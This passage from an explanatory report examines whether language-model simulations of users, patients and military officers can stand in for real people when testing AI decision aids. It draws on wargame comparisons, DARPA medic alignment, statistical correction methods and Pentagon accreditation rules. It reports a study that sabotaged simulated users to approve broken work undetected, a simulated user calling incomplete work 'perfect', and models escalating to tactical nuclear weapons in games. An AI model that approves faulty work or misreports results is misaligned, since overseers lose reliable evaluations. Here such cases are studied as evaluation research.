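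The simulator that was best at ranking ran on GPT-5-mini. One running on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely, both as a group and individually, but ranked about ten pairs incorrectly. Six simulators are too few to prove much, but this fits the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result in suggesting that sounding like the users and predicting their verdict are separate skills.

Zhou and colleagues also sabotaged simulated users in ten different ways, such as telling some to approve broken work and others to favour one agent, to test whether existing measures of realism would detect it. The Carnegie Mellon index detected none of the ten. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and the researchers' own set detected all ten, which is less impressive because they also designed the sabotage. Even their measures of group behaviour couldn't identify a group in which half the users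 had been told to approve broken work.

Simulated users can behave this way without being sabotaged. In one ordinary session, the simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. It called both agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered both images and the other supplied only text to paste into an image generator elsewhere.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

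Most of these comparisons use averages, which can match even when the individual behaviour behind them doesn't. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a repeated game that hundreds of people had played in an earlier experiment. In each round, a player either cooperates with all of their neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators get 7 points each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 points and the cooperator gets none. Two defectors get none.

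The researchers put language models in the same positions in the same network as people. Cooperation fell early on and then levelled off, both among people and among Llama 4 players. Some of this match is due to selection, because the researchers picked Llama 4 from nine models for coming closest to the human data. The match was also loose. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and Llama 4 players 29%.

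The simulation was much further off on how individuals varied, with few simulated players cooperating very often or very rarely. Cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people on the grid and 7 among the simulated players. If both groups roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people cooperated between 20% and 54% of the time, while about two thirds of the simulated players cooperated between 22% and 36% of the time.

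The simulated players also followed different rules from people. After defecting, those on the grid responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones who chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but the rules still didn't match.

This matters for an AI teammate because it works with one officer at a time. Suppose officers accept 70% of recommendations on average. Each officer could accept about seven in ten, or 70 officers in 100 could accept everything and the other 30 nothing. In the second case, a good program would work out within a few recommendations which kind of officer it has, then slow down those who accept everything and explain itself to those who accept nothing. A program tested only with officers who each accept about seven in ten would never need that skill, and testers couldn't tell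 from its average score that the skill was missing.

A simulated person who matches a real person's behavior today may stop matching it when conditions change if the two decide by different rules. For example, a simulated officer may accept 70% of a program's suggestions, as the real officer does, but for different reasons. Their acceptance rates may then diverge after the program makes two mistakes in a row.

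### A trial that would settle it for one use

If an air operations centre wanted to use simulated officers to approve new versions of the tanker program, the developer would need to test the simulated officers on about five versions that differ in quality. One should have a planted fault, such as reading pounds of fuel as kilograms. Two versions are too few because guessing would rank them correctly half the time. Five versions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a fully correct ranking is unlikely to be luck.

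The developer first finalizes the simulated officers, runs all five versions with them, and writes down the predictions before any real officer uses the program. The predictions should include each version's success rate, how the versions rank, and which wrong recommendations officers will accept. Then officers from the units that will use the program work through the same scenarios, some of them at the end of a night shift. They have to be free to ignore the program altogether. The score should be based on where the aircraft and fuel end up.

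The results should be compared with two benchmarks. The first is how well half of the real officers predict the other half, since no simulation can reasonably be expected to do better. The second is the best prediction available without simulated people, such as the program's accuracy when it works alone. In the Oxford study, simulated patients gave better predictions than this second benchmark for naming conditions, but not for choosing what to do.

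The centre should set the pass mark beforehand, based on how it will use the simulated officers. If it uses them only to weed out weak versions, they need to rank the versions in mostly the right order. If it uses them to approve a version for service, they must also predict its success rate accurately for experienced and inexperienced officers separately, and catch the planted fault about as often as real officers do.

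A pass would apply only to that program and those officers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* advises running every task with simulated users, having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks, and checking whether the ranking stays the same. The centre could do this after a major update. Statistical methods can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones. If the simulated officers approve the faulty version and the real ones don't, the developer can still use the simulated officers to look for bugs, but people would again make the approval decisions.

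## Whether simulated experts decide as military experts do

Untrained customers and patients are hard to simulate partly because they leave things out and misunderstand what they hear. Military experts might be easier because they spend years learning to handle similar problems in similar ways, and much of what they learn is in writing. Researchers can check this by running wargames, in which people act as commanders or officials in an invented crisis, then giving a program the same crisis and comparing its decisions with theirs.

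### Computer players before language models

Computers played wargames long before language models existed. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) describes a wargame that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, had fully automated, including the players. The players' reasons for their actions were explicit and reproducible, so people could challenge them. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a later RAND system in which any or all of the players could be programs. RAND built versions of its simulated leaders, "Ivan" for the Soviet Union and "Sam" for the United States, with different temperaments.

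*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) states that early US efforts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. It cites *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), but that article compares two games that people played at RAND in the mid-1950s.

RAND's mathematicians designed one of the games, in which players managed 19 countries on pegboards under fixed rules. A country hit by a first hydrogen-bomb attack typically lost 50% of its capital and 30% of its population. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries.

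RAND's social scientists disliked the design and made their own game, in which specialists acted as governments. Referees decided whether moves were feasible, and a committee added events such as famines and the deaths of important people. Three US diplomats joined the last round, which lasted a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds, and one participant described a "sense of crushing responsibility".

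Emery argues that the realism of the social scientists' game engaged the players' emotions and made them careful. This is plausible, but the games also differed in players, rules and length. Emery acknowledges that nobody knows for certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so easily, so the episode shows very little about computers.

A game's design may change what people do. One designer of the mathematicians' game expected each player to act as "something like an analogue computer", and the players may have done so. A poorly designed game would therefore weaken any comparison between real and simulated experts. The choice of players matters too. Emery cites a study by Pauly of 26 later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which nuclear weapons were used only twice and elite players were more reluctant to use them than other players.

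### The Taiwan Strait game

Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts and language models play the same crisis game separately. In the game, set in 2026, Chinese militia boats crowd a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and fire light weapons at an American helicopter, apparently without causing damage. The American commander does not fire back.

Each team plays the deputy officials who advise the President. In the first move, it can choose one or more of seven orders, which range from holding fire whatever happens to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. Three of the orders concern a new AI defence system, which can choose targets and fire by itself, choose targets but leave the firing to a person, or leave both decisions to people. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

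In the second move, the President has switched the system to automatic regardless of the team's advice, and the system has killed Chinese militia members. The team chooses from 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, calling up reserves and invasion. Together, the two moves offer 21 possible actions.

The researchers varied the AI weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China then tried to change the status quo or keep it, which made eight combinations. For each model and setting, they simulated ten teams of six people in each combination, or 80 games. A single model wrote each team's whole discussion, about 1,050 words per move, followed by the team's choices.

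Lamparth and colleagues presented results from 107 experts at a conference in 2024. For a later version of the study, they doubled the number of experts and added a third model.

| Version | Experts | Teams | GPT-3.5 matched | GPT-4 matched | GPT-4o matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 107 | 21 | 13 of 21 actions | 8 of 21 | Not tested |
| Later | 214 | 48 | 16 of 21 actions | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

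A match here means the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often the model and the experts chose an action. If teams choose an action about half the time, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could count as a match with 48 real teams and 80 simulated ones. With 21 real teams, the gap could be as large as 24 points.

More experts should make real differences easier to detect, so the number of matches would normally fall. It rose instead, perhaps because the added teams happened to play more like the models. The analysis or the simulated games may also have changed, since in the conference version GPT-3.5 responded to the weapon's accuracy but not to the crew's training, and in the later version it did the reverse. The later figures are better to use, but the change shows that a count of matches can be unstable.

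### Where the models and the experts differed

In the later version, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. The researchers count this as restraint, but the militia has already fired on a helicopter, so a captain might read the order as permission to shoot the next time the militia fires. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets while a person decided whether to fire.

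That difference matters most for anyone building a simulated officer, because it concerns how much authority to give an AI. A developer who tested the weapon only with simulated officials would overestimate how willing real officials are to rely on it. In the conference version, GPT-3.5 also let the weapon fire by itself more often than the experts did, but the later version does not report this.

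The models also differed a lot from one another. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and to call up reserves 52 points more often than GPT-4. A developer who switched models would therefore get different decisions from the simulated officials, even with the same instructions.

Adding the President's priorities to the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though they included an instruction to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire but no more likely to shoot first. All the experts saw the priorities, so their effect on the experts' play is unknown.

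The simulated officials hardly argued. Each usually spoke once, stating a preference and agreeing with the others, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players had to discuss their options did not help, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote somewhat better discussions than GPT-3.5.

Longer discussions made the models' choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts. Some of the extra aggression may come from the scoring. It counts 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, so a team that chooses more responses will usually look more aggressive.

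The most damaging result for simulated experts came when the researchers told the models that everyone on a team was a "strict pacifist", or that everyone was an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in either move. If a model plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way, it's unlikely to reproduce the difference between a cautious tanker planner and a bold one. Justus and Baber did change their models' behavior with a single line about risk, but in a hunting game with two options and no team discussion.

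The models' caution also carried over less from the first move to the second. The table shows how often teams were aggressive in the second move, depending on what they did in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a cautious first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

GPT-4 came closest to the experts here, and the newer GPT-4o was about as far from them as GPT-3.5.

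### How a good average can hide a war

Suppose a simulated team and an expert team choose 20 of the 21 actions equally often, but the experts open fire in 2% of games and the simulated team in 25%. The simulation matches the experts on 95% of the actions, and its average gap is only 23 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.1 percentage points, even though it opens fire more than twelve times as often.

Giving more weight to the serious actions would reveal the problem:

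weighted gap = sum over all actions of w × |simulated frequency − expert frequency|,

where the weights w add up to 1. Equal weights give the 1.1 points above. If opening fire gets half the weight, the gap is 0.5 × 23 = 11.5 points. Somebody has to choose the weights before seeing the results, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can make almost any simulation look good or bad. The natural people to choose them are the commanders who would have to live with the mistakes.

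Lamparth and colleagues similarly note that their models and experts agree broadly when every action counts equally, but much less on individual actions. When they plotted all the responses together, the models' choices overlapped with the experts' much more than random choices did. This test is easy to pass, because random choices can include invading China, which a player who understood the briefing would rarely choose.

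### Newer models and students

A newer comparison used more capable models but less experienced people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four crisis exercises that students at US universities had already played. The exercises dealt with the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan and an American wildfire. In each round, a group of students acting for a country or organisation made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from three to six options.

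| Model | Same choice as the students, round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. So the best models did clearly better than chance in round one, but no model clearly did so in round two.

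Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex, but at least part of the fall in agreement has simpler explanations. One is that the models and students agreed most on the wildfire, which had only one round, so its 18 choices count in the results for round one but not round two. If Gemini matched the students on all 18, it matched them on only 16 of the other 45 choices in round one, or 36%, barely above its 33% in round two.

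The students also heard and discussed the results of round one before choosing again. The researchers' prompt asked each model for both rounds at once, and for every country, so the models apparently had to imagine the crisis they were responding to. Human and simulated officers will naturally choose differently if only the humans know how the first round turned out.

The study also lacks a second group of students playing the same country, so it's hard to tell how good a 54% match is. Still, the models' choices matched one another slightly more than they matched the students' choices, which suggests that the models share tendencies that people don't.

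The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, avoiding escalation and working with allies. They seldom reasoned like an adversary, which makes them a weak choice for playing a hostile government. However, these findings depend on how a language model sorted the explanations into types.

### Models playing nuclear powers

Some of the same model families behaved very differently in another game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

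Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when random accidents that Payne had built into the game escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices.

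Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other scenario details. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 as a simulated commander only without deadlines would have thought it unusually restrained.

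No people played the game, so it can't show whether the models were more or less willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data on language models, not people. They regard wargames as a way to study human judgment, including how players argue and what information they ignore, which requires human players. Payne partly agrees, saying that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

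The objection is right about what Payne's games can show, but it doesn't rule out simulated experts in general. Lamparth and colleagues had experts play the same game as the models, and a model that matched the experts' choices would provide some evidence about people. Payne says that study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but this overstates the later results, in which the models also held fire more often.

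Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. Much of the published work on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, with relatively little on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that never become training data. If this is correct, a simulated official will reflect what governments say in public more than what officials say in private.

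The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Models from the same companies presumably learned from much the same books, yet they mostly talked about stability in the student exercises. How a game is set up must matter too, and each of Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser.

Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, help players think through an opponent's options and analyse the notes afterwards. The advantage for a developer short of human data is that every decision in the record still comes from a person.

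### Matching an AI to a medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme is more encouraging for simulated experts. Its researchers measured how each medic makes hard choices and gave the AI the results as targets, instead of telling it what sort of person to be.

McVay and colleagues measured four attributes:

- how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened
- how much the medic favours their own unit
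- how much the medic puts their own safety first
- whether the medic would search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

A language model then rates how strongly each option reflects these attributes, and a simple calculation chooses the option closest to the medic's scores. Kitware, which helped build the system, describes this method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on favouring her own unit and 0.3 on considering blame. The model rates "treat the soldier from her unit first" at 0.9 and 0.4, and "treat the stranger first" at 0.1 and 0.5. The straight-line distance from her scores is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 for treating the soldier first and √(0.7² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.73 for treating the stranger first, so the AI treats the soldier first.

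This may be why measured attributes worked where the "pacifist" label failed. In the Taiwan Strait game, the model had to infer how a pacifist would act, and the label lost its effect during the discussion. Here the scores of the medic the model is meant to match go directly into the calculation that makes the choice. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* presents this separation of rating from choosing as a way to make the AI's reasoning clear, but it also ensures that the medic's scores affect the choice.

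The matched AI came closer to its targets than an ordinary AI did, both on all four attributes and when the targets were real participants' full sets of scores. Participants' trust in an AI correlated with how closely its choices matched their own, at 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. When they had to choose, participants chose the matched AI over the ordinary one 85% of the time.

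A correlation of 0.22 is small. Its square is about 0.05, so matching accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The 85% figure is more impressive and closer to what the programme wanted to know, since Turek, in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The two figures are compatible, because a modest difference in trust can still decide most choices between two options.

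The four attributes do seem to capture something real about the medics. The medics' scores on them also predicted their behavior in a more open virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. McVay and colleagues don't say how strong these effects were.

The AI still differs from a real medic. It would treat two medics with the same four scores as one person, even if they differ in skill, speed and how they react to being tired. It also always takes the option closest to the target, while a real medic may choose differently on another day. The study measured whether medics wanted the AI to decide for them, so it doesn't show whether the AI could take a medic's place in testing another program. That would require knowing when the medic accepts advice and when she overrides it, which the four attributes don't cover.

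People may also prefer an AI that shares their faults. A medic who favours her own unit too much will probably be happy to delegate to an AI that does the same, which would leave patients from other units waiting.

### A fair test of simulated experts

The method from In the Moment and the comparison from the Taiwan Strait game would work well together. Before a wargame, military experts would complete an assessment of how they make hard choices, including how they respond to machine advice. The developer would build one simulated team for each real team and make no further changes. Commanders would list the few actions that matter most, such as opening fire, letting an AI fire by itself or offering a concession.

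The real teams would then play through a crisis over several rounds, with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and a deadline in half of the games. At each decision, the simulated team would receive the same situation its real counterpart had reached, including the results of earlier rounds, and predict the next choice. It would also play the whole game alone, to show whether its small errors add up.

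Simulated teams should be judged mainly by whether each one predicts its real counterpart's choices better than another real team would. If they do, and they also get the listed actions right, supporters of simulated experts would have a strong case, at least for that kind of crisis. If they choose the serious actions about as often as experts overall but don't reflect the differences between teams, a developer could use them to estimate what a typical team does, but not to prepare an AI to work with a particular officer.

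A second assessment of the same experts a few weeks later would show how consistent they are.

Lamparth and colleagues have published their code and game materials, which would save a lot of work in a new study. That study would need a different crisis, because recent models may have been trained on text about the Taiwan Strait game and what the experts did in it.

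## How much human data is needed to check a stand-in

Developers build simulated officers because real ones are hard to get, but a fair test of the simulated ones requires real officers. Critics can object to using stand-ins at all, on the grounds that validating them is circular. A developer needs human data to tell whether a stand-in behaves like a person, but a developer with enough data for that check could have trained and tested the program on it directly, and wouldn't need the stand-in.

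New versions of the program make the problem worse, because a check on this year's version doesn't show whether simulated officers will react to next year's version the way real officers will.

Checking a stand-in often takes much less human data than training does, but this depends on what the developer wants to know.

### Why checking can take less data

Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi to build their two-player proxies. Checking whether a proxy scores as well as people do would take far fewer games. Scores in the two-player games they released average 23.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a random sample of 100 games, about a thousandth of the training data, would usually give the human average to within 0.4 points.

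A trained copy has to handle an enormous number of positions. But the precision of an average score depends only on the number of scores and how much they vary, so a complicated game needs no larger sample than a simple one with the same spread of scores.

Matching the average human score is a weak test because a program can do so while playing differently from people. The researchers also compared how often the proxies and people gave hints, and how much information they had about a card before playing it. Several such measurements can come from the same games.

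For a mission success rate near 70%, about 81 random cases give an estimate to within 10 percentage points, and about 323 give one to within 5. If the developer wants separate estimates for new and experienced officers, by day and by night, each of the four groups needs its own 81 cases. Checking whether a stand-in matches each officer takes 81 cases per officer, which removes most of the saving in human data. The reply to the circularity objection therefore works for a few averages over a whole group of people, but gets weaker as the questions get more detailed.

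Sharing the data also helps. The sessions that 451 people recorded for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* were enough to check 31 simulators. However, all of those people talked to the same agent, so the results may not hold for a newer one.

### Correcting simulated results with human ones

A developer can also use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method for this and reports tests on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. Survey statisticians had long used the same idea to estimate simple averages.

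Real officers work through n scenarios with the program, and simulated officers work through the same n scenarios. The simulated officers also do a much larger number, N, on their own. The developer averages the simulated results, then subtracts the average error found in the paired cases:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(simulated-only case) − (1/n) × Σ [f(paired case) − Y(paired case)].

Here f is 1 if the mission succeeds with the simulated officer and 0 if it fails, and Y is defined the same way for the real officer. Suppose the simulated officers succeed in 79% of their 5,000 cases. In 60 paired cases, they succeed 47 times and the real officers succeed 42 times. The simulated results therefore overestimate success by 5 in 60, or 8.3 points, and subtracting this from 79% gives a corrected estimate of 70.7%.

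A stand-in that is always too easy to work with is therefore no great problem, because a consistent error is easy to subtract. What matters is how unpredictable the errors are. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lands from the truth, is

√(variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N).

If the true success rate is 70%, 60 human cases with no simulation give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.059, or about 6 points. Suppose we add 5,000 simulated cases from a stand-in that gets the same result as the real officer 91% of the time, with its errors split evenly between false successes and false failures. The variance of f − Y is then 0.09, and the standard error falls to √(0.09 ÷ 60 + 0.21 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.039. Getting that precision from people alone would take about 136 cases.

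If the stand-in agrees only 64% of the time, the standard error rises to 0.078, and the developer would have done better to ignore the simulation. Subtracting errors this erratic adds more noise than the extra cases remove. With these numbers, the stand-in has to agree about 79% of the time to match the precision of the human data alone. Two unrelated sets of results with 70% success rates would agree in 58% of cases by chance.

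Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem by giving the stand-in a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average over N cases − simulated average over n cases).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the stand-in. The weighted method sets λ from the data, and in theory the result is essentially never worse than using the human cases alone. The results below are for the example with the best possible weights.

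| Stand-in's agreement with officers | Plain correction: standard error | Worth in human cases | Weighted correction: standard error | Worth in human cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stand-in | 0.059 | 60 | 0.059 | 60 |
| 91% | 0.039 | 136 | 0.037 | 154 |
| 64% | 0.078 | 35 | 0.059 | 61 |

A weight estimated from only 60 cases will be a little off, so the real gains will be somewhat smaller.

The results in the table are a fairly good answer to the circularity objection. A good stand-in can more than double the value of the human data, and would cut the number of officers needed to confirm a ten-point improvement from 580 to about 300. But it can't replace the human data. Even with unlimited simulated cases, the plain correction with the 91% stand-in would have a standard error of 0.039, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 human cases. And 91% may be optimistic.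 For naming medical conditions, the simulated patients in the Oxford study did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so a sensible weight for them would be close to zero.

A stand-in can behave exactly like officers and still do badly here. If luck decided every mission, with a 70% chance of success in each scenario, two real officers would get the same result only 58% of the time, and so would an officer and a perfect copy. Running the stand-in many times on each scenario and using its average success rate instead of a single result fixes this. A perfect copy then does no harm, and it helps to the extent that scenarios differ in difficulty.

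A developer with only 60 human cases may also want to use them to improve the stand-in. The original method doesn't allow this, because a stand-in will look too accurate on cases it has learned from. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this problem by training on part of the data, correcting on the rest, and rotating the parts. This gave more precise results than permanently setting some cases aside for training. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the original correction to language models that answer surveys in place of people, which is close to how developers intend to use simulated officers.

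### Where the correction fails

The correction fixes only the average, which can be right even when the estimates for particular groups are far off. If the simulated officers succeed 20 points too often when they play novices and 20 points too rarely when they play veterans, the errors cancel out when there are equal numbers of each. But the estimate for novices is still 20 points too high, which would mislead a commander who staffs a night shift with them. The 60 cases should also come from 60 different officers, because repeated cases from one officer add less information.

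The paired cases must also resemble real use. Suppose the simulated officers succeed 5 points too often during the day and 20 points too often at night, but all 60 paired cases take place during the day. If the developer subtracts 5 points, the estimate for the night shift will still be 15 points too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of mismatch between the two sets of cases, but no formula can correct for night-time errors that nobody measured.

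Rare failures are the most serious gap. If 60 officers use the program without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be about 5%, because a program that fails in one case in 20 has roughly a 5% chance of having no failures in 60 cases. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 officers to use it without a disaster.

Simulation can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 simulated missions end in disaster, and none of the 60 paired missions do, with either real or simulated officers. The measured error is zero in every pair, so the usual formula gives a disaster rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.08% to 0.32%. But the human evidence is still compatible with a rate of 5%. The formula requires enough errors in the sample to estimate how much they vary, and this sample has none. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes intervals that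 don't depend on large samples, which would be much wider in this case and would better reflect the uncertainty.

### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should divide money between human and synthetic preference data. Preference data, which companies use to train chatbots, consists of pairs of replies with a label showing which is better. The researchers estimated the cost of a human example at $1.30. A synthetic example, in which language models produced both the replies and the label, cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries.

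Researchers trained three small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on equal dollar amounts of human and synthetic data. Another language model then compared their answers with reference answers. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. Further data added little, and one model got worse. At its best, that model's answers beat the reference on helpfulness 88% of the time, but this fell to 79% after $1,000 of synthetic data.

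Spending $1,000 on human data bought 769 examples, which barely helped. At $13,000, the best human source overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it didn't catch up on summaries for any of them. One model's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time before training and 20% of the time after training on 230 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples to get back to 41%.

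Mixing the two didn't help either. The researchers spent $13,000, 95% to 99% of it on human data, and on average the mix did worse than the better source alone in nearly every case. The source of the human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse.

This evidence is useful for chatbots but only partly carries over to team decisions. Language models are fairly good at judging whether a reply is helpful, and the judge in this study agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Nobody has shown anything similar for predicting when an officer will override a recommendation. Preference data also records a single choice, so it can't show errors building up over a long exchange. And since one language model labelled the synthetic data and another scored the results, preferences common to both models may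 have favoured the synthetic data.

The price gap would be even larger for officers, whose decisions cost far more than $1.30 each. That is a stronger reason to use synthetic data where it works, but it doesn't make synthetic data more likely to work.

The early plateau seems more likely to recur in exchanges simulated by a single stand-in. The results also suggest saving scarce human data for checking. The 307 human examples, which cost $400, were nearly wasted as training data, but 307 random cases are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 5 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues did not test that use, and they leave open whether a little well-chosen human data could improve synthetic training.

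### What US defence rules require

The Pentagon's main rule for deciding when to trust a simulation, Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), requires officials to certify the simulation for "a specific intended use", a step called accreditation, and to record which version they certified. Simulated officers accredited to screen out weak versions of the tanker program would therefore need separate accreditation before anyone used them to approve a version for service.

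Stricter rules apply when a simulation replaces live data that a final test would otherwise require. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) bars testers from validating a simulation on data that developers used to create, fit or train it. Under this rule, the circularity objection partly holds, because someone always has to collect fresh data for the check. A strict tester might also refuse Zrnic and Candès's rotation method, even though it never checks a version of the stand-in on a case that version has learned from.

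Testers must also work out in advance how much live data is enough, for example with a sample-size calculation like the one that gave 580 officers. A lack of live data may by itself prevent accreditation. The manual allows testers to extend results to untested conditions using physical laws or other well-established knowledge, but no comparable knowledge exists for predicting how an officer will behave at the end of a night shift. Neither document sets a standard for simulated people.

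The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a separate manual, covers the final testing of AI. It requires testers to evaluate how people and the system work together, including whether users notice and respond to unexpected behaviour. It also provides for simulation of rare and dangerous conditions, which is sensible as long as testers keep in mind that human data can confirm little about the results. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover a tanker program built on a language model, the kind most in need of such rules.

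For earlier tests, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends putting AI in front of its eventual users early and often, and evaluating user training with representative service members instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. It also cautions that simulations are not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI, and that those accredited for conventional systems will probably need new accreditation.

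Other bodies take a similar view of who should take part in testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, describes operational testing as measuring how well a system performs its mission with representative personnel. The *Proposed Standard* (2025) from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, would set methods for testing AI together with its users.

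These rules may change soon. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows no replacement for the 2025 guidebook or for the instruction behind the two test manuals in entries up to April 2026.

### Dividing the work on one tool

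Suppose an air operations centre gets a major update to its tanker program every few months and can spare officers for 120 test cases each time. It could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Find crashes, unit errors and confusing explanations | Simulated officers, in thousands of runs |
| Drop the weakest candidate versions | Simulated officers, if past checks show that they rank versions well |
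| Estimate the success rate in ordinary use | Officers on 60 randomly chosen cases, combined with 5,000 simulated ones |
| Test the most dangerous situations | Officers on 60 cases chosen for the purpose |
| Approve the version for service | The commander, relying mainly on the officers' results |

The first job hardly requires realistic stand-ins. If a simulated officer's odd question makes the program confuse pounds with kilograms, the developer can confirm the bug by looking at the program. The bug needs fixing even if no real officer would ask that question.

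The 60 random cases should include night shifts and inexperienced officers in the same proportions as in everyday work. The other 60 should be situations where a mistake could lose an aircraft, where different simulated officers disagree, or where the program's recommendation is wrong. The centre has to analyse the two sets separately, since averaging them together would make the program look worse than it is in ordinary use.

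Choosing cases this way also partly solves the problem of rare failures. Suppose dangerous situations make up 2% of ordinary missions. If officers get through 60 of these situations without a disaster, the disaster rate in them is probably below 5%, so they lead to disaster in fewer than 0.1% of all missions. Showing this with random cases would take about 3,000. But the result covers only dangers that somebody thought to include. Simulated officers and reports of near misses can help by suggesting more.

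The centre should repeat the officers' tests when any of these changes:

- the model or instructions behind the tanker program, beyond small fixes
- the model behind the simulated officers, even if the tanker program stays the same
- the people who use the program, their training, or what they know about its record
- the way officers respond to it in everyday use

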